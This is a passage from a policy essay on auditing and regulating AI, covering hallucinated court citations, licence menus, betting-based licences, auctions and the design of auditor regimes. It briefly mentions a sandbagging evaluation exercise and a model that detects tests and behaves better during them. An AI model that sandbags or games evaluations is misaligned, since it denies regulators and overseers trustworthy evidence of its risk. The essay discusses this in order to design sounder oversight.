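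Courts could also check citations automatically. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, discusses this idea. A system that rejected filings with nonexistent cases would act as a release gate, and careless filers would learn of their mistake before it did any harm. But a check that only confirms a case exists would still have passed the Delaware brief, which misrepresented real decisions.

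### Why recorded cases rose, and whether they are now falling

The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The number of recorded cases depends on several things at once:

recorded cases = filings drafted with AI × share with a fake × chance that someone notices × chance that the court's decision mentions it

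Greater use of AI surely contributed. Hicks cites a survey in which the share of US summer associates (law students working at firms) who used AI at work rose from 80% in 2025 to 96% in 2026. That increase of a fifth is much too small to explain the growth by itself, but people who represent themselves, whom the survey didn't cover, may have taken up AI much faster.

eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, because in that case researchers should also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This argument is weaker than it looks. If judges in 2023 didn't think to look for invented citations, they wrote no decisions about them, and there is nothing for a researcher to find now.

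Small sanctions may also have contributed, but the counts can't show this because courts didn't set sanctions at random and no comparison group faced larger ones.

The number of cases seems to have started falling in 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he thinks invented citations are not a major problem overall. Clio estimates that there has been about one documented US case for every 41,000 lawsuits filed since the start of 2023.

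Some of the decline may be due to a delay in recording cases. The database has gained about 1,640 cases since mid-December 2025, but the four quarterly figures for 2026 add up to only 1,390. If those figures go by the date of the decision, roughly 250 of the added cases were decided before 2026, although some of these probably date from the last two weeks of December. The figures for the latest quarters are likely to grow as older cases are added. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee counted 76 confirmed and suspected cases in early September, in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), and 100 eight weeks later, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). His total could also include older cases.

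Errors may also have become harder to spot. The drop from 462 to 376 cases could mean that 19% fewer filings contained fakes, or that the number of faulty filings stayed the same while the chance of someone noticing each one fell from 80% to 65%. Detection might fall like this if AI tools now misquote real cases more often than they invent cases.

Checking a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained about them, would separate these explanations, but the sample would have to be so large that only software could check it. Clio estimates that there have been roughly 200 million US filings since 2023, which means about one documented case per 209,000 filings. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that would require checking about 630,000 filings and finding no fakes.

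## Licences and menus that lead developers to reveal their risk

An employer in New York City knows whether it uses a hiring tool, and the city usually doesn't. AI developers similarly know more than regulators about how risky their systems are. A developer has seen its own failed tests and near misses, while the regulator knows only what the developer reports and what auditors find. If the regulator sets one rule for everyone, it will be too strict for some developers and too lax for others.

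As an example of excessive strictness, the economist Roland Fryer writes in *The Economics of Regulating AI* that some companies he worked with abandoned hiring algorithms that made more meritocratic choices than people alone did, because the legal exposure wasn't worth it. He gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how common this is. As a remedy, he proposes letting developers choose between sets of rules, designed so that each kind of developer is better off with the set meant for it. The regulator can then infer a developer's risk from its choice.

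### Two tracks for safe and risky developers

*WSJ Opinion*, a summary of Fryer's March 2026 article in the Wall Street Journal, describes two tracks for developers. On track A, a developer has lighter duties but gives a certified auditor full access. On track B, it discloses nothing but is strictly liable for the harm its system causes, however careful it was.

Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion. A safe developer has a 0.4% chance of one each year and a risky developer has a 2% chance, so track B costs them $4 million and $20 million a year on average. Track A costs $1 million in staff time, and assume that developers on it don't pay for accidents. The auditor flags 50% of risky developers and, by mistake, 5% of safe ones, and a flagged developer pays a penalty F. The risky developer chooses track B if

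1 + 0.5 × F > 20, which means F > $38 million

and the safe developer chooses track A if

1 + 0.05 × F < 4, which means F < $60 million

| Penalty on track A | Cost of track A if safe | Cost of track A if risky | Who chooses what |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1.5 million | $6 million | Both choose A |
| $50 million | $3.5 million | $26 million | Safe chooses A, risky chooses B |
| $100 million | $6 million | $51 million | Both choose B |

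The menu therefore depends on a good auditor. If the auditor flagged only 30% of risky developers, the penalty would have to be above $63 million to keep them off track A, but the safe developer would leave at $60 million. With these costs, the auditor must be more than six times as likely to flag a risky developer as a safe one. In UK AISI's sandbagging exercise, the auditors at first flagged models that weren't sandbagging more often than models that were.

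Limited assets also undermine track B. For a start-up with $100 million in assets, the expected liability is only $2 million if it is risky and $0.4 million if it is safe, so both kinds of start-up would choose track B at any penalty above $2 million.

A developer's choice can also reflect something other than risk. A safe developer would choose track B too if openness cost it $5 million by exposing valuable trade secrets. For frontier AI, the most serious drawback is that the riskiest developers end up on the track without inspections. Liability gives them a reason to be careful, but if they misjudge the danger, the regulator learns of it only after an accident.

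EU law lets some developers of biometric systems choose between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body. Their choice reveals little about their risk because neither route brings heavier liability.

### Licences as bets

A developer that knows its system is unsafe may still apply for approval and hope to pass by luck. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, work through an example with drugs. A trial costs $10 million and leads to the approval of an ineffective drug 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug doesn't work loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million. A pass-or-fail test deters such companies only if

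chance of a wrong approval × profit from approval < cost of the test

The same test can be strict enough for a minor product and far too lax for a very profitable one. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models how applicants respond to approval thresholds and checks the model against public data on drug approvals.

Bates and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no decision with a licence that caps a company's profit, with a higher cap for stronger evidence. The company pays for the test and chooses a licence from a menu before it sees the results. The regulator offers only licences under which a company that breaks the rule could not expect to earn back its costs.

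Testing by betting is a way to construct such licences. Glenn Shafer explains the idea in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019). To test a claim, you bet against it at the odds it implies, and winning a lot of money is strong evidence that the claim is wrong. Here the developer bets against the claim that the system breaks the rule.

Suppose a system must fail fewer than 10% of test cases. The developer pays a fee of $100,000, which becomes its stake. Each case the system passes multiplies the stake by 1.05, and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the system fails exactly 10% of cases, the average multiplier is

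0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

and the developer gains nothing on average. If it fails more often, the developer loses. A system that fails 2% of cases gains 4% per case on average. The final stake is the profit that the licence allows.

| Failures in 100 cases | Profit allowed |
|---|---|
| 2 | $3.6 million |
| 5 | $519,000 |
| 10 | $20,000 |
| 20 | $32 |

A system with a 10% failure rate can still do well through a lucky run of passes, but its chance of ever reaching 20 times the fee is at most 1 in 20.

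That limit holds even if the developer watches the results come in and stops when it is ahead. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) uses this limit to design licences that grow in steps. For example, the regulator could allow $1 million in profit when the stake reaches 20 times the fee and another $5 million when it reaches 100 times. A developer that breaks the rule has at most a 1-in-20 chance of the first payment and a 1-in-100 chance of the second, so it can expect at most $50,000 from each, or $100,000 in total, which is no more than the fee.

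A developer that cares only about average profit would make the largest bet allowed whether it expected its system to fail 2% of cases or 9%, so the size of its bet doesn't reveal how safe it thinks the system is. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that a standard betting formula rewards exaggeration in this way, and constructs menus where an honest claim pays best. In one of them, the developer states in advance how large an improvement it expects, and the payment depends on how close the result is to that claim compared with how close it is to zero.

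### Which rules a licence can enforce

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) apply these licences to AI in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. They prove that the licences can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market and bring every compliant one in if and only if the non-compliant evidence distributions form a closed, convex set.

An evidence distribution is the pattern of results that a system would produce in the long run, such as its approval rate for each group of applicants. The set of non-compliant distributions is convex if any random mix of two of them is also non-compliant. It is closed if it includes its boundary, so a system exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant.

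A provider can switch between two systems at random, and its expected payoff is then an average of the payoffs for each. A licence that loses money for both systems therefore also loses money for the mix. So no menu can keep out both systems and still admit the mix, even if the rule treats the mix as compliant. If the set of non-compliant providers is closed and convex, however, each compliant provider can be offered a licence that is profitable for it and for no non-compliant provider.

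Many sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires a bank's approval rates for two groups to differ by less than 10 percentage points. One system approves 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a bank that picks one of them at random for each applicant approves 50% of each group and complies.

Checklists can fail too, even if each item would be enforceable by itself. If a system must be more than 90% accurate for each of two groups, a regulator could treat all mixes of failing systems as non-compliant. But one failing system might score 100% and 90%, another might score 90% and 100%, and an equal mix of the two would score 95% for both groups. The regulator would therefore have to reject an honest system that scores 94% for both. Singh and colleagues suggest using a weighted average of the groups' accuracy instead.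 That rule is enforceable, but a system could meet it while doing badly for a small group.

Their experiments illustrate the theory on a small scale. In a simulation, a provider mixed three prohibited patterns equally. It got a licence from a regulator that tested against each pattern separately, but not from one that also tested against mixes.

The second experiment dealt with "spurious features", clues that happen to go with the right answer in the training data. The task was to tell land birds from water birds in pictures, and 95% of the water birds used for training appeared against water. One model was trained in the ordinary way and often relied on the background. The other was trained with the aim of doing well on every combination of bird and background. The fee was 15 and the maximum licence was 250. The second model's licence grew to the maximum, while the first model never earned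 back its fee. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as water birds on land. The test was fairly easy for the regulator because it had defined non-compliance using an ordinarily trained model mixed with random guesses, so it already knew what a violator looked like.

In the fairness experiment, simulated providers had to keep the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions below 60 percentage points. Non-compliant providers couldn't profit, but compliant ones began to take part only once their gap was down to about 45 points, so a provider with a gap of 50 points might stay out even though the rule allowed it in. The method compares random pairs made up of one person from each group, so it also counts differences that arise by chance. If a bank approved half of each group, the method would find a difference in half of the pairs. With a more realistic limit of 10 points,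 it would shut out this bank even though its approval rates are equal.

### Auctions for safer models

A developer that only has to reach a threshold has no reason to spend more than that requires. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a reward for doing better. Developers submit their models, and the regulator rejects any below the threshold. It pairs the others at random, and the more compliant model in each pair earns its developer a premium, such as a tax credit or faster review. This is an "all-pay" auction, because developers can't recover what they spent on safety if they lose.

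Let v be what the premium is worth to a developer, and F(v) the share of developers to whom it is worth no more than v. Bornstein and colleagues proved that, beyond the cost of reaching the threshold, the developer's best choice is to spend

v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

If developers' values for the premium are spread evenly between zero and $10 million, a developer that values it at v million dollars spends an extra v²/20 million dollars. A developer that values the premium at $4 million spends an extra $0.8 million, and one that values it at $10 million spends an extra $5 million. The average extra spending is about $1.7 million.

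In simulations, the auction raised spending on compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a threshold alone, but the gain in participation nearly disappeared when the threshold was very cheap or very expensive to reach. The simulated developers followed the theory's formula, so the results don't show how real companies would behave.

The theory assumes that developers and the regulator test on data from the same population, and that more compliance always costs more. To check the second assumption, the researchers trained image classifiers on increasingly balanced data. As the minority group's share rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness fell from 22.6 to 9.4. The model also assumes that every developer must spend the same amount to reach a given level of compliance. A company with better safety researchers could win the premium while spending less, and its rivals might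 then stop competing for it. There are also so few frontier developers that they could agree to barely exceed the threshold and share the premiums.

### What these designs need in practice

All three designs need a trusted measure of compliance. Approval rates and error rates can provide one for loan and hiring systems, but there is no comparable measure of catastrophic risk. Betting also doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed. If the limit is one failure in a million, even the largest possible bet needs about three million consecutive passes to grow 20-fold, the same number the rule of three gives.

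The test data must also be genuine and resemble real use. Ramdas assumes an experiment that the regulator can verify, and considers strategic manipulation of data "arguably impossible to handle". A model that can detect a test and behave better during it could win its developer a generous licence. The evidence can also go out of date if the model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined six language-model providers and found no contract guaranteeing that a model will stay the same. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) proposes contracts that tie a provider's pay to a running test of its answers, to discourage it from silently switching customers to a cheaper model.

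Penalties are another weak point, because the two-track example needs one of more than $38 million and California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. Companies may also respond to a small penalty by changing the violation so that the regulator has to detect it again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this response and finds that better monitoring may only add to the regulator's workload unless investment in it passes a threshold.

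Betting licences avoid the problem of collecting fines, because the developer pays in advance. But the regulator must be able to limit profits, which even the US drug regulator doesn't do. It could instead limit the number of customers who may use a system based on the evidence, which would turn the licence into a staged release.

Finally, developers have to know their own risk. In the two-track example, a risky developer that believes it is safe would choose track A, and the auditor would miss it half the time. A betting licence protects better against honest mistakes, because an overconfident developer still can't expect to earn more than its fee. However, Bates and colleagues acknowledge that it may keep out some compliant developers that dislike risk.

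*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that charging developers for expected harm is also inadequate when their beliefs about risk differ and the regulator can't observe those beliefs. It proposes that the regulator first decide whether a system can be released immediately or needs a limited trial, and then use the trial's results to decide whether to allow its release or withdraw it. For frontier models, this approach seems more realistic than a menu because the developer may know little more than the regulator about what a new model can do.

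## Who runs the audits, who pays, and who checks the auditors

Fines, menus of licences and yearly audits all depend on auditors who investigate thoroughly and report what they find. Whether they do so depends largely on who chooses them, who pays them and whether anyone repeats their work.

In any system of audits, someone has to set the standards, decide who may act as an auditor, gather the evidence, judge it and impose sanctions. A public agency can do all of this itself, or it can leave some of the work to auditors hired by the developer, private verifiers licensed by the government, or outside evaluators who work permanently inside the company.

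| Task | Public agency | Auditor hired by the developer | Licensed verifier | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Legislature and agency | Legislature, plus the developer's own framework | Legislature and licensing body | Mostly the company |
| Approving auditors | Agency hires its own staff | Often nobody | Licensing body | The company, unless a law says otherwise |
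| Gathering evidence | Agency | Auditor | Verifier | Evaluators |
| Judging evidence | Agency | Auditor | Verifier | Evaluators |
| Imposing sanctions | Agency or court | Attorney General or court | Government or court | Nobody |
| Paying | Taxpayers, or a levy on companies | Developer | Usually the developer | Company or donors |

Laws can combine these models. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require very large developers to have both an ordinary outside auditor and a licensed verifier.

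### When public bodies take the lead

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU. They include regimes for aircraft, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. For each one, the paper records who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

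Public bodies did more of the work in industries with high "criticality", by which the researchers mean that the risks are uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, companies' claims are expensive to verify, and the audit involves sensitive information. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in every step. Radio devices are far more numerous and less dangerous, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

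The study bases a rule on this pattern. A public body should do any critical audit itself or appoint the auditor, and other audits should go to whoever has the staff, skills and access to do them efficiently. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that need access to a model's internals or concern national security. Private auditors could review a company's governance and security and run standard benchmarks, with public bodies accrediting them and penalising poor work.

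By the same reasoning, private auditors would suit the loan system from earlier examples, because many lenders use such systems and an audit reveals few dangerous secrets. The Illinois audit also roughly fits the recommendation, since it mainly examines how a company runs its safety procedures. However, Illinois lacks public supervision of auditors.

The evidence behind the rule is thin. Stein and colleagues measured who does the audits but not how well they work. They assumed that a regime is effective when the type of auditor suits the conditions of the industry. Some of their measures are also rough. For example, they used the length of technical standards to indicate how well an industry understands its risks.

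### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, in the same industrial region as the inspection experiment described earlier. Esther Duflo and colleagues published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. One group kept this system. For the other, they changed four things:

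- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no say in the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated about a fifth of the auditor's readings soon after the visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 6%.

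Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully in the reformed group. The main problem was therefore the arrangement rather than a few dishonest individuals.

Plants in the reformed group responded to honest audits by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. In 2015 the regulator added random assignment to its audit rules.

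Under Becker's condition, the fine needed to deter pollution depends heavily on auditors' honesty. If every plant reported as a violator really was one, the old auditors' sensitivity for particulates was 7/59, or 12%. Even with an audit every year, a fine would have to be more than eight times a plant's yearly gain from polluting to deter it. If the reforms cut missed particulate violations by 80%, sensitivity would rise to about 82%, and a fine of about 1.2 times the gain would be enough.

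The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The experiment also dealt with quantities that a second team can measure again. An AI auditor's approval rates or test scores can be checked in a similar way. For example, a second team could rerun a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. A judgement that a developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework is much harder to recheck, because two honest auditors might disagree.

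Random assignment also requires several competent auditors. But even with only three or four, a developer couldn't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and an auditor wouldn't have to please the developer to be hired again.

### Why bounties for auditors can fail

Another way to motivate auditors is to reward them for each violation they find. In the inspection game, a larger reward lowers the violation rate, but this result assumes that the company and the auditor choose at the same time. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) studies what happens if companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave.

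In one simulation, 50 auditors and 50 AI companies gradually copy their more successful peers. A good auditor finds 60% of unsafe companies, while a poor one finds none but has lower costs. A company can always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only when it faces a good auditor.

Suppose a good audit costs $1 million more than a poor one, and the government pays a bounty of $1.2 million for every unsafe company caught. Companies facing a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor earns no bounties and doesn't recover the extra $1 million. It then stops investing in good audits, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a good auditor would still find no unsafe companies.

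Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from those who miss unsafe behaviour. The table compares the two schemes for companies that are safe only when they face a good auditor.

| Payment | Good auditor earns | Poor auditor earns |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million for each unsafe company caught | −$1 million | $0 |
| $1.2 million for every audit, repaid after a miss | $0.2 million | $0 |

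Under the second scheme, auditors profit from deterring violations they never see. In the simulation, many, but not all, auditors then chose to be good. When companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, even a good auditor often misses something and has to return its payment. Adding bounties to this scheme made it less effective.

The difficulty is that the government must discover what the auditor missed. If it discovers only a share m of the misses, a payment of g makes good audits worthwhile when

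g × m > extra cost of a good audit

With m = 10%, the payment would have to exceed $10 million to give the auditor an incentive to do $1 million of extra work. If the government instead rechecked a random 20% of audits and always found what the auditor had missed, $5 million would be enough. The threat of a fine, or of losing a licence worth $10 million in future business, would provide the same incentive without a large payment for every audit.

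Bova et al. also found that stronger incentives for auditors can slow companies down when the risks are low, and that the benefits of the scheme shrink when there are only about ten AI companies, which is closer to the situation at the frontier. In their model, private auditors balance safety and speed better than direct government regulation when the risks are uncertain. However, the model leaves out the collusion that was common in Gujarat.

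### Audits that online platforms pay for

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a precedent for making large technology companies pay for their own audits. It requires yearly audits only for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an independent auditor to check whether it meets its duties under the act, including those to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society. Large accounting firms did much of the work for the first audit reports, which platforms published in late 2024.

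The DSA limits some of the conflicts that arise when a company pays its auditor:

- The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must not do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee can't depend on the result.

If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has one month to adopt its recommendations or explain why it hasn't.

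Regulators still need to be able to enforce the rules independently of the audits. The European Commission imposed its first DSA fine, of €120 million, on the social network X in December 2025. It had opened the investigation behind it in December 2023, before any platform had published an audit report. Companies also pay the Commission a supervision levy of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Under the DSA, company money already goes into a central pool, as in Gujarat, but the pool pays for public supervisors, and platforms choose their own auditors.

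### Rules for auditors in the United States

The Illinois General Assembly's act takes a similar approach with fewer restrictions. A large frontier developer hires and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have proven competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, unredacted, but can require the auditor to read it on the premises and forbid copies or notes.

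These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribery, but as in Gujarat, an auditor that issues a harsh report can still lose a client. The audit section doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve the same developer, and it doesn't assign a state body to approve auditors or repeat their work. The developer redacts the report before a copy goes to the Attorney General, who enforces the act.

Developers may also try to influence what the audit report contains. The law firm Cooley warns them that audit reports can become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to consider legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but it gives developers a reason to keep unwelcome findings out of writing.

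California took the opposite approach in September 2026, adopting two laws that regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. The first, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending them on grounds such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. Verifiers may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess.

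A developer's main legal reason to hire a verifier is that courts can consider the audit in a lawsuit over harm, although it doesn't settle the case. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a permanent commission to write the standards, according to the California State Assembly. The final law relies on the existing agency and on working groups that must include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology best, but they will help write the criteria for their own employers' auditors.

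The second law requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with state law without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the official summaries of several versions. An early version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. In the final summary, the ban on seeking or accepting such a job applies only during the audit, so an auditor could give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

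Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797 asks a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license verifiers, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, helped lawmakers with the Illinois and California measures.

Illinois's audits begin in January 2028. California must have its criteria for verifiers by the same date, but its register doesn't have to open until a year later, so developers may have to judge for themselves which auditors are competent in the first round of audits. The FRONTIER Act would combine mandatory audits with federal licences for some of the auditors, which none of the three states has done.

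### What the public institutes can do

The EU AI Office comes closest to being a single public agency that handles standards, evaluations and penalties. It helps set standards through the code of practice, and it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then impose a fine. The code also draws on private evaluators. MINT Research notes that companies that sign the code must give qualified independent evaluators enough access, information and time.

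For high-risk products, the EU relies on notified bodies, which are licensed auditors that the manufacturer chooses and pays. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body approved its quality system. The body was licensed, but its inspectors announced their visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence before they arrived. A 2017 EU regulation made unannounced inspections of medical device makers compulsory.

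UK AISI and its American counterpart can gather and judge evidence but can't impose sanctions, and developers can refuse to let them test a model. They have an advantage over private auditors because they don't need a developer's fees. But they do need its cooperation, so they may hesitate to publish a result that would lead the developer to refuse them access to its next model. A legal right of access would remove that pressure.

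### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every frontier developer give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to verify safety practices and report incidents. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first step in a plan to slow down AI development, and that Anthropic committed to it immediately, without waiting for other companies. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

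Permanent evaluators would solve several problems with ordinary audits. Because they would always be present, a developer couldn't clean up before they arrived. They could also see models that the company uses only internally, and learn about a skipped test within days. To protect the evaluators from company pressure, Amodei also offered them the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and the freedom to publish their findings without its editorial control, with only limited redactions.

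Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent, but bank examiners have far more power than the evaluators he proposed, who could only investigate and report. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking law, points out that examiners can order a large bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. She argues that if AI companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and are free to ignore them, the result looks like an internal compliance department, which a company can set up without any new policy. Her objections appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report.

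Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, confirms that evaluators have no veto. He thinks they can still make sure a developer knows about a risk when it decides whether to release a model. He also thinks judging a whole system may require access to its instructions, tools, permissions and logs. Permanent evaluators could presumably see these more easily than outsiders.

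In the penalty formula, embedded evaluators raise the chance of finding a violation but do not by themselves raise the chance that a sanction follows. If their published report showed that a developer had broken its own safety framework, the Attorney General of California could use it as evidence in a lawsuit. The evaluators' lack of power would matter less if a public authority read their reports and acted on them.

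Capture is harder to prevent. Even honest evaluators who spend years in an office may come to share the assumptions of the people around them, make friends there or hope for a job. Hill says that bank supervisors failed to prevent major collapses and were often accused afterwards of being too close to the banks. US banking regulators have rules against capture. For example, a senior examiner can't work for a bank they supervised until a year after leaving the regulator.

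Under Amodei's arrangement, evaluators' right to publish addresses censorship, but it won't help if they no longer want to write anything critical. Fixed terms, a ban on later employment and a public body that selects the evaluators would protect better. Anthropic has also faced allegations of conflicts of interest involving evaluators it suggested. METR, which Amodei named, published sharp criticism of Anthropic's risk reports in October and November. This is some evidence against capture, but it comes from the arrangement's first weeks, and the main danger grows over years.

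### Are there enough auditors?

Nobody knows how many people can competently audit a frontier model, partly because there is no register of them yet. Demand is easier to estimate. Stein and colleagues think that examining a model for a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If ten large developers were each audited for four threats once a year, and each audit took twelve people three months, the work would require 10 × 4 × 12 × 0.25 = 120 full-time auditors. That is a small number, but many of the people with the right skills already work for the companies that would be audited.

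Money is a smaller obstacle. Yearly audits of ten developers would cost $10 million at $1 million each, the low end of the estimate for a moderate-assurance audit. By comparison, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Supervising auditors also costs money. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running an earlier version of the auditor programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

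If public bodies do the audits themselves, they will need many more people. Stein and colleagues scaled the staff of comparable US regulators to the size of the country's AI industry, then about $25 billion a year. This gave 600 to 900 auditors based on aviation, 100 to 200 based on medical devices, and fewer than 30 based on accounting, where private firms do most of the work. They concluded that a jurisdiction like the United States may need hundreds, but describe the estimate as rough. One weakness is that the method doubles the number of auditors when the industry's revenue doubles, even if the number of developers and models stays the same.

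The American institute is much smaller than that. Assuming, for illustration, that an employee costs $250,000 a year including equipment and overheads, its $10 million budget would pay for 40 people, and the British institute's budget, about eight times as large, would pay for 320. A levy on developers could fund the difference. At the same cost per employee, 200 public auditors would cost $50 million a year, or $5 million for each of ten developers, which is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion. From 2027, New York and Illinois will charge large frontier developers to help cover the cost of administering their laws. If the states extended these charges to pay for audits and assigned the auditors themselves, they would have two of the main elements of the Gujarat reform.

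Keeping staff may be harder than paying for them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing California's frontier AI law, argues that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The pool of experts is small. According to the report's contributor notes, one of its 18 writers and advisers has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to a California state agency. Such moves spread knowledge in both directions, but a regulator that keeps losing trained staff to industry will be short of experienced auditors. A long ban on auditors joining companies they have audited would protect their independence, but it could also discourage good candidates from becoming auditors.

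Auditors who gain deeper access also become targets for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation with employee-level access to several frontier developers would be a far more attractive target for a hostile state, and small non-profits will struggle to match the developers' security.

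Accounting firms could fill part of the gap. They have large staffs, established security and long experience of checking whether companies follow their procedures. California's registration law also exempts qualifying accountants from some of its requirements. These firms could review test records and interview managers, which is much of what the Illinois audit involves. Testing a model for hidden dangerous abilities takes different skills, and governments and developers will compete for the same few hundred people who have them.
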